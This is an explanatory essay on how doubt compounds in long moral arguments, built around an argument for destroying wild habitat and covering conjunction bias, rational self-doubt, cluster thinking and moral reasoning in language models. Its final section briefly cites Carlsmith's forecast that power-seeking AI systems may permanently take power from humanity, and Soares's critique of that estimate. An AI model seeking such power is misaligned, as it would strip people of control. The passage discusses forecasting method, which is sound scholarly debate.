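# How errors build up in long chains of moral reasoning, in people and in AI models

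## What a chain of moral reasoning is

Moral reasoning is explicit thinking about what one morally ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes such reasoning as a responsible attempt to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. It is often short, as in "you promised, so you should go." Moral philosophers, and lately language models (the programs behind chatbots), also produce long arguments in which each step relies on the one before, so one bad step can spoil the conclusion. Such an argument is a chain, and each step adds one premise or draws one inference. Here is an example with six premises.

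1. Suffering is bad whoever suffers it.
2. Most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy.
3. A life with more suffering than enjoyment is better not begun.
4. We ought to prevent great harm when we can do so at small moral cost.
5. Destroying habitat prevents many such lives without worse side effects.
6. No right or duty forbids it.

So we ought to destroy habitat.

There is a case for each premise, but almost everyone rejects the conclusion. Tomasik (2016) defended a similar argument in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*. He notes that in most species, mothers bear enormous numbers of offspring, most of which die painfully before maturity. Small animals are far too numerous for anyone to look after, so he thinks the best available option is to have fewer of them. He grants that burning a rainforest causes severe suffering in the short run, but weighs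 this against the decades of smaller populations that follow. His conclusion, that people should in general encourage habitat loss rather than oppose it, is a little milder than the one above, but it would still appal most conservationists. Much of the groundwork comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argued in 1995 that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. Ng shares the early steps of the argument but opposes destroying habitat, because he expects that people will eventually be able to help wild animals.

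### Premises that must all hold, and reasons that stand alone

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have false premises and a false conclusion. For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, it follows that all toasters are time-travel devices.

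The wild-animal argument is close to valid, though its single "so" stands for several inferences. Premises 1, 2 and 3 yield an intermediate conclusion, that most wild animals have lives that would have been better not begun. With premise 5, this yields a second conclusion, that destroying habitat prevents great harm. Premises 5 and 6 yield a third, that the moral cost of destroying habitat is small. Premise 4 then combines with these conclusions to yield a duty to destroy habitat. Counted this way, the argument has six premises and four inferences, or ten steps, though someone else could reasonably divide it into more or fewer. The number of steps matters to anyone who multiplies the chances of error together.

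*The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) describes the three usual ways premises fit together. Premises are linked when they support a conclusion jointly and convergent when they support it separately. In a serial argument, one conclusion serves as a premise for the next. The wild-animal argument is both linked and serial, so if someone rejects premise 3, for example, the other five no longer establish the conclusion.

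Hitchcock (2014) uses an argument against capital punishment as his model of convergence in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*. The argument is that the death penalty violates human rights codes, cannot be reversed if the person turns out to be innocent, deters no better than a long prison term, and is not needed to stop the convicted from offending again. If the claim about deterrence is wrong, the case is weaker, but the other three considerations still count against execution.

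Scholars disagree about how much independent arguments strengthen a claim when combined. Hitchcock reports a formula by Selinger that uses a scale where 0 is wholly unacceptable, 1/2 is neutral and 1 is wholly acceptable. Under this formula, two arguments that would each raise a claim to 3/4 together raise it to 7/8. The philosopher John Pollock doubted that independent reasons add up, and gave the claim only the strength of its best single argument. Even on his view, an extra independent argument does no harm, whereas an extra linked premise is one more thing that has to be true.

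The line between the two structures can blur. Yu gives an example that can fairly be read either way: a man's swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, therefore he has been swimming. Real texts also mix the two structures. Tomasik gives two replies to Ng's advice to wait for better technology. He doubts that anyone could much improve the lives of insects and small sea creatures without "god-like technology". He also appeals to the principle that creating a bad life is wrong but failing to create a good one is not, which philosophers call the Asymmetry. On that principle, preventing bad lives now outweighs speculative happiness later. A critic who refutes one reply must still answer the other. To judge how fragile a long argument is, one therefore has to know which of its parts support the conclusion only in combination.

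### Four kinds of error

The most obvious error is a false premise. In practice, a premise is more often doubtful than known to be false, and the doubt can be expressed as a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident someone is that a claim is true. Premise 2 is an example of how a credence can change. Tomasik cited a 1995 result by Ng that rested on an evolutionary model. Three years later, Ng himself helped to withdraw the result when Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the model. The corrected model leaves it ambiguous whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. This removes one support for premise 2 but does not show that it is false. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, goes further and argues that nobody can show wild lives to be good or bad on balance, since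 nobody knows how many hours of grazing would make up for five minutes of being eaten alive.

A chain can also fail through a bad inference, where the conclusion does not follow from the premises even if they are all true. Basketballs are round and the Earth is round, but it does not follow that the Earth is a basketball. Such errors are harder to spot in moral arguments. For example, "most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy" does not imply that wild animals taken together suffer more than they enjoy. Suppose nine animals each have a life worth −1 and a tenth has a life worth +20. Most of them suffer more than they enjoy, but the total is +11. Destroying their habitat would remove the tenth life along with the other nine, so premise 5 holds only if its "side effects" include the good lives lost.

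Sometimes every sentence in an argument looks true because a word has changed its meaning between one sentence and the next, which logicians call equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example, an argument that death must be happiness because both are "the end of life". "End" means stopping in one premise and purpose in the other. Tomasik noticed a similar risk in his own essay, where he had used "habitat" as a plain word for plant growth that feeds sentient animals. A rancher who irrigates a pristine desert for cattle destroys a habitat in the ordinary sense but increases plant growth and, with it, probably the number of animals that suffer. An argument about plant growth therefore does not always support a conclusion about habitat, and Tomasik later wished he had chosen another title. A word's meaning can also change gradually, as may happen in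 spectrum arguments, which go from one case to a very different one through many cases that each differ slightly from the last.

The fourth error, an omitted consideration, is the hardest to find because no sentence on the page is wrong. It arises because most moral reasons are defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat their support for a conclusion, whereas new premises never undo the conclusion of a strictly valid argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the moral version to David Ross, who in 1930 described prima facie obligations, which give good but defeasible grounds for thinking that one ought to act. A further fact may outweigh such a reason, cancel it or reverse it. For example, the fact that an act would give pleasure usually counts in its favour, but it counts against the act if those pleased are people who enjoy the suffering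 of others.

Premise 6 protects the wild-animal argument against omissions by denying that any right or duty blocks the conclusion. Without it, a reader who thinks of a neglected duty could accept every premise and still resist the conclusion, whereas now such a duty would make premise 6 false. So whether a neglected consideration counts as an omission depends partly on how the author has written the argument. Premises 1 to 4 don't mention Ng's hope of helping animals later, and premise 5 covers it only if "side effects" include the loss of a better future.

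Any of the four errors is a reason to reject the argument, but not a reason to think its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

### Ethical frameworks

Whether someone who accepts premises 1 to 5 also accepts premise 6 depends on their ethical framework, their general account of what makes acts right. Utilitarianism judges acts by the total of good and bad that results. Rights then matter only through their effects, so a utilitarian who grants the first five premises has little left to dispute. Deontology holds that duties and rights limit what one may do even for the sake of a better total, so a deontologist can accept the first five premises and reject premise 6. A utilitarian shift is a move, by a person or a model, towards accepting harm to some for a greater total benefit.

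Moral frameworks do not settle such arguments by themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral theory may itself be overturned when its concrete implications do not sit well with us on due reflection. A shocking conclusion can therefore count against the premises that support it.

### Chains of thought in language models

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained it by prompting, for example by asking for reasoning step by step. Developers then began to train models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes their usual output as reasoning between two markers, followed by the final answer. A chain of thought need not be a chain in the sense defined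 earlier. The answer may depend on each line, or the text may justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

Thinking mode is a setting that makes a model reason at more length before it answers, without changing the underlying model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, explains how one model can work with thinking on or off. The developers took a model that already reasoned at length and trained it further on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, using a flag in the prompt to indicate the mode. In the examples without thinking, they left the space for reasoning empty. The resulting model could also answer from incomplete reasoning, so a user can limit how much it reasons by setting a "thinking budget".

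Comparing a model's answers to the same case with thinking on and off is an imperfect test of what deliberation does to moral judgment, for two reasons. The first is that the model can still reason with thinking off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Qwen3 sets of mathematics and science problems with thinking switched off, and had another model judge the outputs. Between 92 and 100 per cent of them still contained reasoning, which had moved from the thinking block into the visible answer. These were hard technical problems, and a short moral question may prompt less reasoning.

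Thinking mode also means different things at different companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, first with thinking off (or at its minimum, for Google's Gemini) and then with it on at a light setting. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens for reasoning, or about two sentences, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639, or several pages (a token is a word or part of a word). A "thinking mode" result averaged across these models therefore combines very different amounts of reasoning.

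### More extreme, more consistent, easier to sway

People worry that long deliberation makes moral judgments more extreme, hope that it makes them more consistent, and disagree about whether it makes them easier to sway. Testing any of these claims requires first deciding what to count.

A moral judgment can be "extreme" in two senses. It can be a rating near the end of a scale, measured by its distance from the midpoint. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required), a move from 5 to 7 is a move to the extreme. It can also be a verdict far from common morality, measured by the share of ordinary respondents who reject it. A judgment can be extreme in one sense but not the other. Nearly everyone would put torture for amusement at the very end of a scale of wrongness, so that verdict is extreme only in the first sense. Someone who is, on balance, slightly in favour of destroying habitat gives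 a mild rating to a verdict that is extreme in the second sense. Neither sense is the same as credence, so Madur was right to ask the models for a confidence rating separately from the verdict. An extreme verdict can still be correct, as the condemnation of slavery was when it was far from common morality in much of the world.

A human or AI judge is more consistent the more often it gives the same verdict when a scenario changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Madur measured this in two ways. The first used ten scenarios, each worded in two ways with the same meaning, and the score was the fraction of pairs that received the same verdict. The second used ten other scenarios, each in three versions that varied a trait of the people involved, such as race, age or religion, and the score was the fraction of triplets in which the verdicts differed. The second score is harder to interpret because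 one of the traits was criminal history, which can matter morally. Consistency also doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that answered "forbidden" to every scenario would score perfectly on both measures.

A person or model is easier to sway if their verdict changes more often under some outside influence, such as a counterargument, a user who disagrees, or a different order of cases. A flip is a change of verdict on the same case after something else has changed. Measuring sway requires a baseline, because a model's verdicts sometimes vary without any such influence. When Madur gave the same model each scenario three times in the same mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Only flips beyond that rate are evidence of sway. Good reasoning sometimes requires changing a verdict, so a fair test compares good arguments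 with bad ones. It also helps to record whether the stated justification changed, since a model can keep its verdict but replace a utilitarian defence with a deontological one. Madur counted these framework shifts separately from flips.

### Three views of long moral arguments

One view is that the length of an argument like the wild-animal one is itself a reason to distrust it, because the chance of error grows as steps are added, an effect called compounding. A second view is that if the premises are true and the inferences good, one should accept the conclusion, however strange it is. A third is that the chain is usually a rationalisation, meaning that it supplies reasons for a verdict already reached on other grounds.

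## The case for distrusting long moral arguments

A reader may find no fault with any single premise of the wild-animal argument and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. The argument works only if all six premises are true, and a reader can think each one probable while being fairly sure that at least one is false.

### The product rule

A conditional credence, written P(B given A), is how confident someone should be in B on the supposition that A is true. Probability theory defines it as the credence in both claims together, divided by the credence in A:

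P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two premises:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

To add a third premise, one treats "A and B" as a single claim and applies the rule again. Doing this for every premise in turn gives:

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … and so on to the last premise

Each factor is at most 1, so adding a premise either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Here is the calculation for the wild-animal argument, with illustrative credences.

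| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Credence that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suffering is bad whoever suffers it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 3. A life with more suffering than enjoyment is better not begun | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 4. We ought to prevent great harm at small moral cost | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 5. Destroying habitat prevents many such lives without worse side effects | 0.5 | 0.19 |
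| 6. No right or duty forbids it | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Someone with these credences thinks no premise is more likely to be false than true, but should be 88 per cent confident that at least one of the six is false. They should therefore not accept the conclusion, even if they can't say where the argument goes wrong, although saying so sounds evasive. For all six premises to have an even chance of being true together, each would need a credence of about 0.89. The four inferences could also fail, and with the original credences in the premises, a credence of 0.95 in each inference would lower the probability that the whole argument holds to about 0.09.

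In this calculation, doubtful premises matter more than the number of premises. Twenty premises at 0.99 each have a product of 0.82, whereas premises 5 and 6 alone have a product of 0.3. A long argument deserves suspicion mainly because it has more premises that could be doubtful. Each credence also has to be conditional on the earlier premises, since premises can support one another. Critics warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many stages, gives each too low a probability, and so makes almost anything look improbable.

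The product is the credence that the argument is sound, which is a different thing from the credence that its conclusion is true. If the inferences are valid, the conclusion C is certain when all the premises hold, and it may be true anyway when some of them fail:

P(C) = P(all) + (1 − P(all)) × P(C given that some premise fails)

So 0.12 is a minimum. If the conclusion has a 5 per cent chance of being true when the argument fails, its total credence is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.05, or about 0.16. If that chance is 50 per cent, the total is 0.56.

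Which of these is more accurate depends partly on which premise is likely to fail. If premise 6 is false, some right or duty forbids destroying habitat, and the conclusion is false too. If premise 2 is false, the conclusion could still be reached another way, since a few very bad lives can outweigh many mildly good ones. In general, though, a conclusion that almost everyone rejects has little support besides the chain that leads to it, so the last factor is small. The duty to keep promises has many other sources of support, so the failure of one long argument for it would hardly matter. The case for distrust is therefore strongest against conclusions that are surprising and depend on a single argument.

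### How people judge conjunctions

Few readers of a moral argument multiply the probabilities of its steps. They form an impression of how plausible the whole is, and experiments suggest that this impression tends to be too favourable. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambles, one of which depended on a single event and the other on a series of such events. Such a choice can mislead. A bet on drawing red seven times running from a bag that is nine-tenths red, with the marble put back each time, is slightly worse than a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red, because 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48. But the high chance of red on each draw can easily make the first bet look better.

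Bar-Hillel found that people's estimates of the probability of a compound event were too close to the probabilities of its components. They overestimated conjunctions, the chance that several things all happen, and underestimated disjunctions, the chance that at least one of them happens. Both errors make a long argument seem stronger than it is, because people overestimate the chance that all six of its premises are true and underestimate the chance that at least one is false.

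In later experiments, people estimated probabilities as numbers. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) used events that required three independent things to happen. A conjunction can never be more probable than its least likely part, but fewer than half of the respondents kept to that limit consistently. Those who did still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and whether people answered in percentages or chances. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so there may be no single mistake to correct.

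The most detailed figures come from Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny's *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013). They showed 29 students at the University of Basel five boxes on a screen, each with its own mixture of solid and striped marbles. Most of the students had taken a statistics course. The students watched 40 draws from each box, then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing two given kinds from two boxes. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus. They then repeated the whole procedure.

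The students overestimated the probability of single draws by an average of only 0.03 in the first round and 0.04 in the second, but they overestimated pairs by 0.18 and then 0.17. About half of the estimates for pairs broke the rule that a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. Seeing more draws made the students better at ranking the pairs from likely to unlikely but left the overestimation almost unchanged, which suggests that the error came from how they combined the probabilities.

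Nilsson and colleagues think that most people judge the chance of two events both happening by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, with more weight on the less likely event, when they should multiply. If the lower probability gets four-fifths of the weight, events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.56 instead of 0.40. An average never falls below its lowest number, but a product keeps falling as more probabilities below 1 are included. The plain average of the six credences in the table is 0.72, about six times their product.

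Applying the marble results to moral premises is an extrapolation. Nobody has an objective probability for "no right or duty forbids it" to compare with a reader's estimate, so the size of the error in moral arguments is unknown. People probably overestimate there too, because the error seems to come from how they combine the probabilities rather than from anything specific to marbles. In a second experiment, memory aids that displayed the separate probabilities reduced the overestimation. Writing a credence beside each premise may therefore help even a reader who never calculates the combined probability.

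### Doubting one's own reasoning

The credences in the table come from someone's reasoning, which may be faulty. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observes that the rules of mathematics are certain but people make mistakes when applying them. He argues that anyone who finishes a calculation should therefore form a second judgment about how often their reasoning has gone wrong in the past. Merchants don't rely on their skill at addition alone for long accounts, and set out their books in a way that helps guard against errors. A mathematician becomes more confident of a new proof each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve, and most of all when scholars generally accept it.

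This is good advice so far, and moral arguments do poorly by it. They have no check like the one in bookkeeping, where an addition error keeps the books from balancing. The wild-animal conclusion also fails the test of others' approval, since almost everyone rejects it.

Hume then argues that the second judgment, about one's own reliability, is also fallible, so it needs correcting by a third, the third by a fourth, and so on without end. Each correction lowers the original probability, "till at last there remain nothing" of it. He did not expect anyone to stop believing things as a result, because he thought that after the first or second correction the mind finds the exercise forced and unnatural, and later doubts have less effect. He took this to show that belief belongs more to feeling than to pure reasoning.

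The endless version fails because a person whose judgment was unreliable may still have got the right answer, and the formula for P(C) has a second term for that possibility. Without that term, each doubt would multiply the credence by, say, 0.95, and the regress would destroy all confidence. Suppose someone would give an answer a credence of 0.95 if their assessment of it was reliable and 0.6 if it was not, and that the same two numbers apply to the assessment of that assessment, and so on. One round of doubt leaves a credence of 0.95, two rounds leave 0.933, and three leave 0.926. Further rounds make less and less difference, and the credence never falls below 0.923.

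In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican notes that Hume's argument has recently found many defenders, who reject the older objection that repeated reflection need not lower a probability. Millican objects instead that reason never obliges anyone to keep repeating the doubt. He thinks commentators missed this because they rarely worked through a particular example. Neither objection applies to Hume's first step, so someone who has just worked through a long argument should still ask how often they get such things right.

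In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013), the philosopher Joshua Schechter turned that first step into an argument about long deductions. He argues against the principle of closure, which holds that whatever a person competently deduces from justified beliefs is also justified. Philosophers already knew that closure has trouble with deductions from many premises. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, I may be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, but not in concluding that they all will. The usual explanation is that the small risk of error in each premise adds up when someone combines them. This leaves a narrower version of closure, for deductions from a single premise. If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, so the deduction seems to add no risk.

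Schechter argues that even the narrower principle is false. In the example, a thinker makes a very long series of simple deductions, each with one premise, and uses the conclusion of each as the premise of the next. The thinker has excellent grounds for the first premise, makes no mistakes, and has no other evidence about the conclusion. Knowing that people make mistakes, the thinker should still suspect one somewhere in so long a series, and it would be irresponsible to be confident of the conclusion. If the first belief is justified and the last one isn't, justification must have been lost along the way, although no particular step accounts for the loss. If the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand per step, the probability that the whole series is free of mistakes falls to about a half after 700 steps.

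Schechter uses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga to argue that the thinker lacks justification for the conclusion itself, not just for believing that they are justified. A pilot works out which way to turn the plane, then learns that at this altitude she probably has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that causes errors in reasoning and that she could not detect herself. In fact she is fine and her calculation is correct, but it would still be irresponsible to turn the wheel without checking the figures. The natural explanation is that she is no longer justified in believing the result.

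Another reply, adapted from David Lewis, is that nobody can coherently distrust their own basic rules of inference. Similarly, a consumer magazine that rated other magazines more reliable than itself would be giving readers contradictory advice about whether to trust it. Schechter is not entirely sure how to answer this argument. He suspects it is flawed but points out that, whether or not it is, it misses the main worry, because a thinker can trust a rule completely and still fear having misapplied it through inattention or fever.

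A critic might also object that his reasoning proves too much, since it seems to apply to every rule, including the rules for checking other rules, so that nobody could ever simply think. He answers that people should check as much as is reasonable given their time and abilities, and may then stop. Unlike Hume in his regress argument, he doesn't think repeated checking must reduce a person's credences to nothing, because someone who reflects on their own fallibility has no reason to assume that their credences are too high more often than too low.

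The wild-animal argument has only four inferences. If they were as simple as the ones Schechter has in mind, the risk of a mistake in them would be negligible compared with the doubt about the premises. But inferences in ethics are seldom that simple. Even a careful reader can miss the unjustified step from "most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy" to a claim about wild animals taken together. Schechter says mathematicians can rely on very long proofs because others check them, test the results against examples and compare them with expert intuition, and because a flawed proof can usually be repaired. When people test a moral argument against examples and intuition, a surprising conclusion often fails.

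### Limiting the weight of one argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that lowering a number, the remedy discussed so far, is often not enough, because the person lowering it is guessing. His 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, describes cluster thinking as an alternative to sequence thinking. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model, takes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows, in the form "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X". Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs what each one recommends by how robust that perspective is, meaning roughly how likely it is to survive more information and more thought.

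His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to improve the odds of space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each, then lowers both estimates to be careful. Two cuts of 50 per cent divide the vaccination estimate by four. The space estimate is cut by 95 per cent for speculative figures, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent for unfavourable expert opinion and 95 per cent for a poor track record for charities of that type, which together divide it by 8,000. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which it easily could be given how many people might one day live on other planets.

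The cluster thinker considers the same facts, but counts the calculation in favour of space as only one point for that charity, and a weak one because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the track record and the quality of the organisation are more reliable and all favour vaccines, so the cluster thinker chooses vaccines. This happens because cluster thinking limits how much an uncertain perspective can count, whatever its conclusion. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

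So the enormous number of insects and small fish cannot settle the wild-animal argument. The six-premise chain is one perspective. Others are the judgment of nearly everyone who has considered destroying nature on purpose and Ng's expectation that people will eventually be able to help wild animals. If the chain is fragile, doubling the number of insects would not strengthen it, but better evidence about how insects live would, as would a second argument that reached the same conclusion from different premises.

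Karnofsky also argues for what he calls regression to normality, the principle that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be before anyone acts on it. He asks readers to imagine being drunk and reasoning their way to jumping from a height. A drunk person cannot fix this by giving the reasoning less weight, because the same impaired brain would decide how much less. It works better to set a firm limit on what such reasoning can lead to. He also thinks people using sequence thinking accept too readily that the ends justify the means, and gives as an example the harm people have done on the basis of Marxist reasoning.

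Karnofsky admits that cluster thinking has drawbacks. It can give "this charity is better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which looks absurd if the second claim is true. Deferring to what seems normal can also sustain very bad beliefs. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions to criticism and generates ideas that deference to conventional wisdom would have suppressed. He was slow to accept several conclusions that he now considers extremely important, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic and he underestimated how much work lay behind them. He recommends using sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make decisions.

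In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a test for styles of argument rather than single cases. He calls it galaxy brain resistance, after the internet joke about overly clever ideas. According to the definition quoted in the forum post *Galaxy brain resistance*, the term means how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to argue for whatever one likes, including a conclusion already reached for other reasons. He compares it to falsifiability in science: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing."

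One way to apply the test is to try to reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. The wild-animal argument is easy to reverse. If premise 2 said that most wild animals enjoy more than they suffer, and premises 3 and 5 were adjusted to match, the argument would yield a duty to spread habitat as widely as possible. That alone proves little, because any valid form of argument gives different results from different premises. It becomes a problem when the arguer has only their own inclinations as a basis for choosing the premise. After Groff and Ng corrected the evolutionary model behind premise 2, it no longer supported either version over the other. Karnofsky similarly complains that long calculations with guessed inputs often seem able to produce any result one wants.

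Buterin recommends holding to some deontological principles that override slick reasoning, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgment. A fixed principle may be mistaken, and it will then block good arguments along with bad ones. A style of argument that fails the test gives no evidence either way, so its conclusion is as likely as it was before anyone argued for it.

### Belief and action

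On this view, someone who shares the credences in the table should give the conclusion of the wild-animal argument a credence only a little above 0.12, unless they have other grounds for it. They can decline to believe the conclusion without knowing which step fails. But they shouldn't treat the argument as worthless, because it may justify a real change of mind, such as raising their credence to 0.15 in a conclusion that at first looked absurd.

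What to do is less clear, because people often act on things they think improbable. Suppose that destroying a habitat would prevent 100 units of harm if all six premises are true and would do 10 units of harm if any is false. The expected result is 0.12 × 100 − 0.88 × 10, or 3.2 units of harm prevented, so going ahead has the better expected result even though the argument is probably unsound. If the second figure is 15, the expected result is −1.2, and leaving the habitat alone is better. Nobody knows either figure nearly that precisely. If premise 6 is false, destroying the habitat would also violate a right, and it is not obvious that a violated right belongs on the same scale as suffering.

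Karnofsky discusses the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson defended it with ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true, their product is between 0.001 and 0.11. Hanson thought that good enough, given what is at stake for the person frozen. Karnofsky objects that the result would be far too high if one of the ten deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked an eleventh, very unlikely condition. Large stakes don't protect against that kind of error, and they make a small error in a probability matter more.

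He leaves open doing harm for the sake of a distant benefit, but the worse the means, the more robust the case for the end has to be, and a large claimed benefit does not count as robustness. This rule leaves a good deal of room to act on doubtful arguments when the action is mild. A credence of 0.12 that wild animals need fewer habitats could justify paying for research into how they live. The same credence that a common practice is gravely wrong might be reason enough to give it up if doing so is a small sacrifice. Burning a rainforest needs a more robust case, because even Tomasik grants that the fire itself causes severe suffering, and nobody could restore the forest if premise 5 turned out to be false.

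## The case for following a long argument to a surprising conclusion

If the inferences in the wild-animal argument are valid, its six premises and the denial of its conclusion can't all be true. At least one of these seven claims is false, though each looks acceptable, and the argument's length doesn't determine which. This is a problem for anyone who rejects the conclusion without naming a false premise. People who favour following such arguments think the rest of us give up a premise too readily, because we overestimate how fast doubt accumulates and how strongly a feeling of absurdity counts against a conclusion.

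### When multiplying misleads

The product rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about the numbers people put into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a claim into stages makes it look too improbable. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his three reasons why this can happen. When people estimate a later stage, they don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding even an almost certain stage lowers the overall probability too much.

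Yudkowsky's example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the late stages by his existing opinion of Trump, when he should have asked what he would think of a candidate who had already survived the early ones. One forecast proves little, since improbable things happen, but the mistake is easy to make.

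Refusing to assign probabilities close to 1 can make a long argument look much less probable than it is. If a reader, out of modesty, never gives any premise more than 0.95, the combined probability of twenty truisms is 0.36, and the reader has to conclude that at least one of them is probably false. Someone who wants a claim to look improbable can exploit this by splitting it into more premises. Premise 1 of the wild-animal argument, that suffering is bad whoever suffers it, could become separate premises about mammals, birds, fish and insects. A reader who would give the original premise 0.95 would arrive at only 0.81 after giving each of the four new ones 0.95.

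The dependence between premises causes a different problem. Conditional credences allow for it, but they are hard to estimate, and it is tempting to ask only how plausible each premise is by itself. The product of such standalone credences is correct if the premises are independent. Otherwise it may be too high or too low, and only these limits are certain:

P(all) ≤ the smallest of the credences

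P(all) ≥ 1 − (the sum of each premise's chance of being false), or 0 if that is negative

| Six premises, each with a credence of | Lowest possible P(all) | P(all) if independent | Highest possible P(all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The probability that all six premises are true is highest when they are all true together or all false together, and lowest when they are false together as rarely as possible. At a credence of 0.8, each premise is false in a fifth of the possibilities, so six premises are enough for every possibility to contain a false one, and the probability that all are true can be 0. At 0.95, at most 30 per cent of the possibilities contain a false premise, so the probability is at least 0.7. If the six credences given earlier for the wild-animal argument had been standalone, the probability that all its premises are true could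 have been anything from 0 to 0.5, with 0.12 only one possible value.

Moral premises often support one another. A reader might be evenly divided between two ethical frameworks, one that makes all six premises of an argument certain and one that gives each premise an independent probability of 0.6. The reader's credence in each premise is then 0.8. Multiplying the six credences gives 0.26, but the probability that all six premises are true is 0.52, because there is a one-half chance that the first framework is right and they are all true together. Premises can also count against one another. The more seriously someone takes the suffering of animals, as premise 1 requires, the more likely they may be to think that animals have a right not to lose their habitat, which would make premise 6 false. Dependence between premises is therefore a reason to redo the estimate, and the new figure could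 be higher or lower.

The most detailed dispute about this method concerns a forecast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). Carlsmith set out six premises which together imply that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave a 65 per cent probability to the first, that building the relevant kind of system will be possible and affordable by then. Assuming the earlier premises in each case, he gave 80 per cent to the second, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and 40 per cent to the third, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5 per cent.

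Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's 5 per cent figure may come mostly from the method. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half. Whatever the subject, six premises then give about 1 in 64, or 1.5 per cent, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's figure is between the two. Soares's own quick estimate was 77 per cent when he divided the argument into three premises and about 69 per cent when he divided it into six, even though he was watching for this effect.

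He also thinks it matters which side has to satisfy all the conditions. Survival can be made to look improbable in the same way, by requiring enough time to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, multiplying them gives survival a 22.5 per cent chance. He recommends breaking both sides into their premises. The claim that we ought to preserve wild habitats also rests on premises, such as that the animals' lives are worth protecting or that wild nature is valuable enough to outweigh their suffering. A reader who multiplies probabilities only for the conclusion they dislike is not comparing the two fairly.

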